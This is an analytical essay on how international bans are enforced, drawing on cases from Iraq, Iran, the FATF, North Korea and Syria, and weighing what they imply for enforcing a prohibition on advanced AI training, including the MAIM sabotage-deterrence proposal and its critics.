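European and American governments could slow the spread of British power at sea because they had navies or valuable trade of their own, but the rulers of Lagos had neither. Members of the British Parliament who disliked the expense also acted as a check. In 1865 a parliamentary committee recommended preparing to withdraw from most West African settlements, but the government kept Lagos.

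### Iraq from the ceasefire to the invasion

Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up the weapons that UN inspectors came to look for. It also required Iraq to accept a border with Kuwait that a UN commission would mark out, pay compensation for its invasion and renounce terrorism. These demands were backed by an embargo the Council had imposed in 1990 and by the armed forces of the countries that had just driven Iraq out of Kuwait.

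Under the resolution, countries could buy Iraqi oil again once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Some of the governments enforcing the embargo wanted more than disarmament. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met those obligations. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein's government. Iraqi officials who knew of both had little reason to expect a reward for disarming.

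The Council couldn't correct this, because its embargo had no end date. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to lift it, so a majority that wanted to reward Iraq could not do so. Diplomats called this the "reverse veto". The Council has since put time limits on many of its sanctions, so a government that wants them to continue must persuade the others to renew them.

American, British and French aircraft also patrolled zones in the north and south of Iraq where Iraqi aircraft could not fly. The three governments wanted to protect Kurds and Shia Muslims from Saddam's forces, and they cited a separate resolution that condemned repression but didn't authorise force. France left the northern patrols in 1996 and the southern ones in 1998. In 2002 American commanders used the southern patrols, which had been set up to protect civilians, to bomb air defences and communications in preparation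 for an invasion.

The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, after the Council declined to authorise it. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the Council's 1990 permission to use force, and that Iraq's breach of its disarmament duties had revived it. Kofi Annan later called the war illegal. American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

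An occupation authority then governed Iraq for over a year. It dissolved the army, let foreigners own most kinds of business outright, and capped income tax at 15 per cent. The legal case for invading rested on disarmament, but the Council and the occupiers had between them also imposed a border and a tax on Iraq.

One reasonable objection to counting this as spread is that many members of the American government wanted Saddam gone before the inspections failed, and the attacks of September 2001 made them more willing to go to war. On this reading, the ban gave people who already had the aims and the army a legal argument and a dispute with the inspectors. This doesn't weaken the use step, because a holder of force who already has other purposes is more likely to pursue them. But it means critics should worry less about a ban corrupting its enforcer and more about who volunteers to enforce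 it.

### Iran's nuclear sites

In the Iran case, the enforcers have stated their aims in public several times. Israel's aims were broad from the beginning of its attack on 13 June 2025. It struck missile forces and senior officers as well as nuclear sites, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu urged Iranians to stand up to their government.

The American aim was narrower. After the United States bombed the sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, President Trump said the objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and stop its nuclear threat, according to the Miller Center's transcript. The British foreign secretary told the House of Commons that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had described the action as "intentionally limited" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 23rd June 2025*, 2025). A ceasefire followed within days, and the United States did not bomb Iran again for eight months.

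The first American strikes kept fairly close to the ban, but the threat that came with them was wider. Trump said in the same address that Iran must now make peace and that many targets were left if it didn't. This is linkage in Art's sense, since the demonstration of force at Fordo was meant to influence Iran's behaviour on other matters.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, and their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the address printed in CTV News' *Read US President Trump's statement on Iran in full*, Trump still promised that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon, but he also promised to destroy its missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy and stop its allied militias from destabilising the region. He told Iranians to "take over your government" when the bombing was over. A day later he urged them to take back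 their country, in a speech transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces an Iran Attack* (2026).

Some of these aims are related to the nuclear ban. Missiles could deliver a warhead, and missiles and air defences protect the sites that a violator wants to keep. The later aims on the list are less closely related. Iran's navy could not have delivered a nuclear weapon to the United States, and Trump supported his case with grievances going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, so the ban had become one part of a wider dispute.

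Trump then narrowed the stated American aims again. House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that he called for the government's overthrow and later said regime change had already occurred, although Khamenei's son had succeeded his father. In November he said regime change "was never a criteria" for him and that his main concern had always been to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon (World Israel News' *Trump* (2026)). In early December he said he was not seeking it but would be "fine" with it (IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*).

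It is hard to know how seriously to take any one of these statements, but the bombs fell on what the February address described, which is better evidence of the aims than a recollection nine months later. The retreat also fits Baldwin's view of power, since aircraft that could wreck an enrichment hall could also kill a ruler but could not choose his successor. Early in the war, RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) warned that trying to change a regime and end a nuclear programme from the air alone involved many unknowns.

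Iran's resistance meanwhile led to an aim that nobody had announced in February. Iran responded to the attacks by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and on 13 April the United States began blockading Iranian ports. A memorandum in June lifted both blockades, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after attacks on merchant ships. By late August there were no talks and both blockades were back, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

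In early December, the American command for the region said its ships had redirected at least 163 vessels, CBS News reported in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump argued that the blockade kept Iran in check and that he no longer needed a deal. IBTimes UK reported that Iran's consumer prices had risen 88.7 per cent in the year to October and that American convoys were protecting about two thirds of the Gulf's oil exports.

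The war had closed the strait, and reopening it had become one of the war's main purposes. Force can spread to new ends in this way even when the enforcer acts in good faith. A violator that fights back will hit whatever the enforcer's allies value most, and the enforcer then has to protect it. A charter could forbid its enforcer to overthrow governments, but it could hardly forbid it to defend shipping against retaliation for its own strikes.

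The war also drew in a government that had tried to limit its involvement. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said he did not believe in "regime change from the skies", and Britain took no part in the strikes. On 1 March he let the United States use British bases for what he called a specific and limited defensive purpose, destroying Iranian missiles at source. By 20 March, the House of Commons Library reports, the permission also covered attacks on missile sites that threatened ships in the strait. The British government had a sensible reason for this extension, which came within nineteen days of the original permission.

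### A blacklist without police

Trager and colleagues took the country lists of the Financial Action Task Force as a model for AI certification. The task force has no soldiers or police. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, calling on governments to make money laundering a crime and on banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

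The members then extended the standards to other purposes. In 1996 they widened them from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, they added terrorist financing. They added the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the task force's mandate in 2008 and to its standards in 2012, when they also added tax crimes. Since 2019 the standards have also covered cryptocurrency businesses.

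Each addition used nearly the same procedures. A bank that checks who owns an account can look for a drug trafficker or for someone buying centrifuge parts, so adapting the checks to a new purpose takes little extra work. Member governments made these changes openly and by agreement, unlike the American agents who hid antennas in UN relay stations in Iraq. Many people would also approve of most of the results.

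The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a second list of high-risk countries, against which it can ask its members to take countermeasures. Banks and investors do most of the enforcing by avoiding listed countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Few small countries can ignore a loss of that size, and most countries subject to the task force's standards have no seat of their own among the members who write them.

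Governments have also used the rules against their own critics. In 2001 the task force recommended that governments keep terrorists from abusing non-profit organisations, and several governments cited this recommendation when they restricted charities and human rights groups. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but many of its articles gave the interior ministry more power to inspect associations and suspend their staff. The task force had warned in 2016 that the rule should apply only to organisations at real risk, and in 2021 it began a study of such unintended consequences.

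The main restraint on the task force has been its habit of deciding by consensus. Its members suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but they have not put Russia on the blacklist, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Consensus slows the task force when powerful members disagree, but it didn't slow the extensions of 1996 and 2001, because the members wanted them.

Over about thirty years, the task force's remit grew from drug money to the proceeds of most serious crimes, and its penalty falls on a country's whole economy. Defenders of outcasting can fairly say that this does not resemble a world state, because the task force cannot arrest anyone and its subject is still money. But a certification body for AI would start with a broader subject than drug money, since so many goods might depend on AI.

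### Mandates that stayed narrow

Some institutions have stayed within their limited tasks, and international law has a principle against exceeding them. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war, given their effects on health and the environment. In July 1996 the court voted eleven to three not to answer. It held that the organisation could deal with the health effects of any event, including a nuclear explosion, but that those effects did not depend on whether the explosion was lawful.

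The court relied on the principle of speciality. Under this legal rule, an international organisation has only the powers that its members give it for its purposes, while states have general competence. The court applied this limit to an organisation with an obvious interest in the subject.

As an exception to this principle, the court accepts implied powers, which an organisation's charter omits but its tasks require. It found that addressing the legality of nuclear weapons was not necessary for protecting health. An organisation responsible for stopping every violation of a ban could make a stronger case for implied powers, because almost any means of finding or defeating a violator would help with that task. This argument is close to Hobbes's claim that a right to the end brings a right to the means. Judges would have to decide how closely a power must be connected to the task.

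The health organisation also had nothing to gain by defying the judges, and the UN General Assembly, which has a broader mandate, obtained an opinion on nuclear weapons the same day. The ruling shows that a court can confine an organisation that has lawyers and doctors, but it is little evidence about whether a court could confine one that has bombers.

The campaign against piracy off Somalia is better evidence because it involved warships. In June 2008 the Security Council allowed states to enter Somali waters to stop pirates, and in December it allowed them to act on land as well. The European Union, NATO, China, India, Russia and others sent ships. The permission depended on the Somali government's consent, lasted about a year at a time, and expressly applied only to Somalia. Foreign forces hardly ever used the power to act on land. Pirate attacks fell sharply after 2011, and the permission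 lapsed in March 2022.

The campaign against Somali piracy resembles Lagos, except that no government took a port and the legal power to use force did end, though only about ten years after the attacks had fallen. The power's short terms and the need for Somali consent probably helped, since a navy that overreached could have lost its permission at the next renewal. The presence of rival navies in the same waters probably helped too. But the European force later took on monitoring drug smuggling and illegal fishing, and Somalia had nothing as valuable as control of the Gulf's oil.

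The parties to the Montreal Protocol also extended it beyond its original purpose of protecting the ozone layer. Manufacturers had replaced the banned chemicals with others that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase those down too. This didn't reduce any country's independence, because the change binds only the countries that ratify it.

The narrower mandates differ from Lagos and Iraq mostly in needing renewed consent. The Somali permission would end unless the Council and the Somali government kept agreeing to it, whereas the embargo on Iraq would continue unless every permanent member agreed to end it. Designers can choose either rule without relying on officials to be virtuous. But a ban on AI training that lapsed whenever one government declined to renew it would be easy to escape.

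### What five cases can show

No central body with its own army has ever enforced a prohibition, so none of these cases tests the force that Clark and Sohn designed. Four of the five concern one strong state or a small group led by one, and the United States is prominent in all of those except the campaign against the slave trade. The cases are also well known partly because the enforcement had large consequences, so they can show how force used for one ban comes to serve other ends, but not how often this happens.

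The record includes no central force, so it could overstate or understate the risk that one would serve other ends. Britain and the United States already had merchants to protect, old enemies and elections to win when they began enforcing bans. A new world force would have none of these, so its defenders could expect it to face fewer temptations. But outside powers also limited what Britain and the United States could do. France and the United States kept British captains from boarding their ships for decades, and no country could do the same to an enforcer able to defeat any navy.

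The cases count against both dispersed enforcement and a central force, though they are more direct evidence about dispersed enforcement. National armies can already serve other ends, and advocates of dispersed enforcement conclude that a ban creates no new holder of power. But in Lagos and Iraq, the ban gave governments a presence in another country, a legal argument and allies they might not otherwise have had. Even Prohibition, enforced by an ordinary national government, produced search powers that the government had lacked before.

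Scher and colleagues' limits on strikes against AI hardware, including the rule against using one as a pretext for regime change, address some of this danger. The June 2025 strikes would have come fairly close to meeting those limits, but the war that began eight months later would clearly have failed them. The American government justified the 2026 attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, which is also the draft's legal basis for enforcement by force.

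The United States could still use its veto on the draft's council to block a finding that its own strike had gone too far. China could respond by refusing to approve later American proposals, and fear of losing that cooperation might discourage a government from widening its aims. This would restrain both governments if they wanted the ban more than whatever else they could gain from the strike. In the Iranian case, the enforcer's other aims were decades old, and no partner whose cooperation it needed blocked them.

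## Whether states can stop a determined or powerful violator

Iran was much weaker than the two countries that bombed it, and both had wanted to act for years. Dispersed enforcement also has to work when the violator is strong, or when nobody is eager to act. If it fails in those cases, the superiority step looks more convincing, because the ban would seem to need an enforcer that could defeat anyone.

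### After detection

Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when officials were arguing about how to detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. Iklé, an American strategist, pointed out that detection alone deters nobody. A government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

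Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military balance from measures that punish. Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, because the violator ends up no worse off than before. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 30 to a government and the chance of detection is 80 per cent. If other states only restore the balance, the government gains 30 one time in five and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 6. Other states would have to add a penalty of more than 7.5 to make cheating a loss on average. If the chance of detection were only 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 30.

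He doubted that injured countries would impose such penalties. A government might not want to risk harming other policies that seemed more important than an "accomplished evasion", and people around the world forget quickly. He expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. To deter the adventurous, citizens would have to accept higher military spending and the risk of a new arms race.

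Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more ways to respond, including specialised inspectorates and multilateral sanctions. But he found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Governments also disagreed about evidence. In the 1980s, many American allies didn't believe the Reagan administration's accusation that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Dorn and Scott (2000) observe that violators usually claim to be keeping the rules, and therefore argue that an impartial body should decide before anyone acts.

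### Do most states need forcing?

Iklé's question matters less if governments rarely cheat. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states generally tend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then follow the rules routinely because they lack time to reconsider every decision. Anyone who proposes an outright violation has to win over colleagues who expect to comply.

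Chayes and Chayes argue that most violations come from vague treaty wording, lack of time or lack of means. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the controlled chemicals. Most of those that hadn't were developing countries without the staff to collect the data, so technical help was useful and punishment would have been pointless. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They admit that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply, but defend the claim as a useful assumption.

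In "On Compliance", Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as a speed limit works even if the average driver goes slightly over it. They expect stricter standards for security treaties. Their examples of successful pressure include American pressure that ended plans for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. They also counted North Korea as a success because it had just admitted inspectors. The article appeared in spring 1993, and that March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

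Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually good but think we can learn little from it. They compare it to a school board that cuts rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no increase, because the orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose treaties they can keep. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

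In one model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting only two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the punishment must cost the cheat at least what the cheat gains, regardless of how much harm the cheating did.

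Downs and colleagues think several celebrated treaties were shallow. The 1979 SALT II agreement would have allowed each superpower's stock of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They cite economists who found that the Montreal Protocol mostly wrote down cuts that countries were already prepared to make, which weakens the protocol as an example of successful exclusion. They concede that the later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles went deeper, with few provisions for punishment, but the Soviet system was then collapsing, so it is hard to know what Moscow would have done without the treaties.

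They don't conclude that the world needs a central force, and suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralised. But their argument suggests that an AI ban would be hard to enforce. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the many countries that had no plans to build a bomb, and it let the five strongest nuclear powers keep theirs. A ban on advanced AI training would also require little of most countries, but it would require the most of the United States and China, the two governments that are hardest to punish.

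### Who pays for punishment

A treaty violation often threatens only a few members. Roberts noticed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, while East Asian governments took little interest in restoring Iraq's.

Suppose that punishing a violator costs 10 and brings eight states a total benefit of 40, split equally. Each state gains 5, so a state that punished the violator alone would lose 5, and none does it. They could share the cost and pay 1.25 each, but each would do better by letting the other seven pay. A penalty of more than 1.25 for not contributing would solve this. Trager and colleagues' rule that a country loses its certificate if it keeps trading with a violator is meant to provide such a penalty.

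Now suppose two of the states gain 15 each, and the other six share the remaining 10. Either of the two would gain 5 by acting alone. Dispersed enforcement therefore tends to depend on a few strong states with a lot at stake. Each of the two would still prefer the other to act, since it would then gain the full 15 without acting itself. If they can't coordinate, acting and waiting are equally good for each state when it expects the other to act one time in three. If each does act one time in three, neither acts in four cases out of nine.

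This leaves open who enforces the ban against the two strong states. If one of them is the violator and its resistance raises the cost of punishment to 60, punishment costs more than it is worth to all the others together. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would do better to let the violation go. Punishment would be worth much more if a violation threatened everyone's survival, as Scher and colleagues believe a superintelligence would. But a violator with nuclear weapons can threaten everyone's survival too, so the cost of punishment rises along with the benefit.

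### Enforcers who waited

A study by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) examines four well-documented violations, beginning with Germany's after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The Allies had inspectors in Germany until 1927 and were far stronger than Germany throughout the 1920s. They knew about many of the violations but did little to stop them. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of the British one.

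The Allies had the superiority that Craig thinks an enforcer needs, but the ban failed because they didn't use it early enough. British and French voters didn't want another war, and some thought the treaty was unfair. By the time the danger was obvious, Germany was much harder to fight.

After the IAEA found that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared, the agency demanded to see two waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The American government considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and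 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said that sanctions played an important part in the agreement, although the Security Council had never voted on the ones that Washington proposed.

The agreement broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal. The Security Council didn't penalise the withdrawal, and imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested missiles and a nuclear bomb in 2006. North Korea had carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. By then the Council had banned most of the country's exports, including coal and textiles, and had capped its oil imports.

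The sanctions hurt North Korea's economy, but it kept its nuclear weapons. Nearly all its trade is with China, whose leaders dislike the weapons but fear a collapse on their border more. China could have crippled North Korea's economy, but it had more to lose from doing so than governments with less influence. In March 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, weakened enforcement further by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

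A nuclear ban can survive one determined violator. Roberts warned in 2001 that failure in both North Korea and Iraq might unravel the whole treaty system. Iraq turned out to have disarmed, and no other country left the treaty in the twenty years after North Korea withdrew. South Korea and Japan relied on American protection and didn't build bombs.

### Syria

Syria is the best recent example of a government that gave up banned weapons under the threat of force. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama, who had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, prepared air strikes. The British House of Commons voted against joining him, and Congress seemed unlikely to approve. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed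 over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

Bashar al-Assad's government remained in power and used chemical weapons again. Syrian forces dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that countries may keep for peaceful purposes, and in April 2017 they used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the aircraft had come from. A year later, according to OPCW investigators, Syrian forces killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma. The United States, Britain and France then bombed three sites.

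The American threat to attack in 2013 led to the removal of far more chemicals than the later strikes did, largely because Russia wanted to prevent an attack and could put pressure on Assad. Once Russian aircraft were fighting on his side, a larger attack risked a clash with Russia, so the strikes were brief and changed little. Chemical inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in. That fits Roberts's finding about regime change, although the rebels weren't enforcing the ban.

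### Weapons given up without force

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before telling anyone outside the country about them. Its leaders felt safer once Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and they were preparing to hand over power at home. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes, and each country's armed forces worried about the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's sites. Chayes and Chayes count all three countries as evidence that the norm against nuclear weapons influenced governments outside the treaty.

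The agency is a good precedent for a ban between equals, since neither country could have defeated the other easily. But neither had a bomb to give up, and both had mostly stopped wanting one before they agreed to the ban. They were also emerging from military rule under civilian governments that wanted better relations.

Later events made giving up nuclear weapons or programmes look riskier. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996, in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, under sanctions and soon after the invasion of Iraq, so its choice was only partly free. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

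### When the violator is a great power

The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to stop China from getting the bomb in the 1960s. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask Nikita Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would help to stop China's programme, and Khrushchev wasn't interested. The Johnson administration considered bombing the Chinese sites and decided against it a few weeks before China's first test in October 1964. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. Neither superpower ever attacked them. China hadn't promised not to build a bomb, so it wasn't a violator, but both superpowers wanted to stop it and were far stronger, and they still thought an attack wasn't worth the consequences.

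The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The convention had no inspectors, and any complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When a defector described the programme in 1989, the American and British governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to damage his reforms. Iklé had predicted this kind of restraint. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

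The outcome was different for a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required such radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Reagan administration insisted that the Soviet Union remove it before any new treaty on strategic weapons. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted that it had been illegal. The United States did not threaten force. The radar was too large to hide, and the Soviet leaders gave it up because they wanted the new treaty more.

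A great power can also escape a limit legally. The Sustainable Development Policy Institute, a research centre in Pakistan, notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and attached conditions to its membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical inspection on national security grounds. Nobody punished the United States for leaving the one treaty or attaching conditions to the other. Doing the same might at least have damaged a smaller country's reputation, and Blandford (2011) argues in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that other states can treat a broken agreement as a sign of danger. A strong country may easily withstand such damage.

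### Deterrence by rearmament

In a 1962 article, Thomas Schelling argued that disarmament wouldn't end deterrence, because states would still know how to rearm. A government that broke the ban would expect the others to rearm in reply, so no one would need superior force to deter it. The ban would be stable if a head start brought little advantage.

By 2009 Schelling had become much more pessimistic. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he asked what would happen after nuclear disarmament if a major war broke out or seemed likely. The United States had needed about five years to build its first bombs, but an experienced country might need only weeks. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so every responsible government would assume that others had hidden some and would hide some itself. The first country to rebuild a few weapons could use them to destroy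 its rivals' facilities or to demand that they let in inspectors. He expected a "nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries kept rearmament plans on constant alert, with targets already chosen.

The danger depends on how long the violator would be the only country with nuclear weapons. Suppose two former nuclear powers can each build a weapon in eight weeks, and each would need three weeks to notice that the other had started. The one that starts first then has the only nuclear weapons for three weeks. Faster detection would shorten that period, as would faster building by the country that responds. But the head start matters only if a few weapons can stop the rival from finishing its own.

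Deudney's fortified and mutually monitored storage sites deal with part of this, but Schelling doubted such arrangements. He thought that storing warheads away from their missiles gives an enemy more ways to disable them, and that inspecting the sites reveals where to aim. Inspections that shorten the gap can therefore also make a head start more useful.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, replied that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. It added that the two wouldn't have disarmed without first improving their relations, so the panic Schelling feared would have little cause. The claim about hiding seems right for most countries, but a government can also seize material openly. Japan had over 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory at the end of 2023, more than a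 thousand times what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The claim about relations is plausible at the moment of disarmament, but relations can worsen again, and a ban meant to last has to survive that.

Rearmament is an even weaker deterrent for an AI ban. If one government began training a banned system, its rivals could threaten to train their own. The threat would frighten a government that wanted to win a race, but carrying it out would restart the race the ban was meant to prevent. If the systems were uncontrollable, a second one would only add to the danger.

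### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, suggested deterring states by threatening their AI projects, an approach they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with espionage and covert interference, and go as far as open attacks on data centres. Each government would hold back because it expected its own bid to fail.

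Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this already roughly describes the world, because advanced AI projects are large, exposed and fairly easy to disrupt. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by explaining beforehand how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing. They pay particular attention to projects in which AI systems take over AI research, because these might advance too quickly for anyone to respond.

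MAIM would enforce something close to a single prohibition without a treaty, a council or a central force. Each rival would only need to be able to spoil one project, which is much easier than defeating the other in a war, so the means step becomes less demanding. But the plan doesn't avoid conversion. Access to a rival's networks would also serve ordinary espionage, and every government would have a respectable reason to seek that access.

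Most of the published criticism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) dates from 2025. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned its comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would recognize, such as the destruction of a city. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, at a project that hadn't yet hurt anybody. The target's leaders might see this as the start of a war.

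David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the general idea but argued that the trigger was too vague and might come too late. Rivals would struggle to see when AI systems had taken over research inside a company, and might then have little time left to act. He wanted earlier limits that outsiders could observe. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that observation would still be difficult, because chips and buildings are poor evidence of progress that comes from better algorithms, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubted that sabotage would stop a project reliably enough to deter it.

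Sabotage may delay a determined state without stopping it. A computer attack that came to light in 2010, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and within a few years had many more. Such a delay may be useful if governments use it to negotiate. Sabotage is less useful as a deterrent, because a government that can rebuild may accept the loss and hide its next project better.

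Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics that deterrence has never depended on perfectly clear limits, and that the alternatives look worse. Their reply answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about visibility. Uncertainty about where the limit lies can make a government more careful, but a government confident of staying hidden has no reason to be. A ban with declared sites and inspectors would help, since any undeclared cluster would itself be suspicious. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as backing for a treaty, its role in Scher and colleagues' Protective Actions, than as a replacement for one.

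### How far the strongest can be bound

The United States and China could probably hold each other to a ban for as long as both preferred it to a race and each could see enough of what the other was doing. The closest precedent is the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the conditions there were favourable. The radar stood in plain view for years, and an early-warning radar couldn't win a war by itself. An AI project might be decisive, and could go far beyond Scher and colleagues' limit within months. If either member of their two-member council broke the ban, the council could respond in that time only if the other member was willing to act alone.

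A central force would help with some of these problems. It couldn't leave enforcement to others, so it wouldn't wait as the states do in the eight-state example. A violator also couldn't win it over with trade or an alliance as easily as it can a government. But it would face the same artillery around Seoul and the same Russian missiles as a coalition of states, and no nuclear power would disarm just to make an AI ban easier to enforce.

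The failures of dispersed enforcement therefore strengthen the case for a superior force mainly in a world that has already disarmed. With present arsenals, neither a world body nor the strongest coalition could assemble such a force. The United States and China can make violations easier to detect, give each other more to lose from a violation, and prepare to disrupt a forbidden project early. But if either decided that a banned system was worth a war, the other would have to fight or let the project go ahead.
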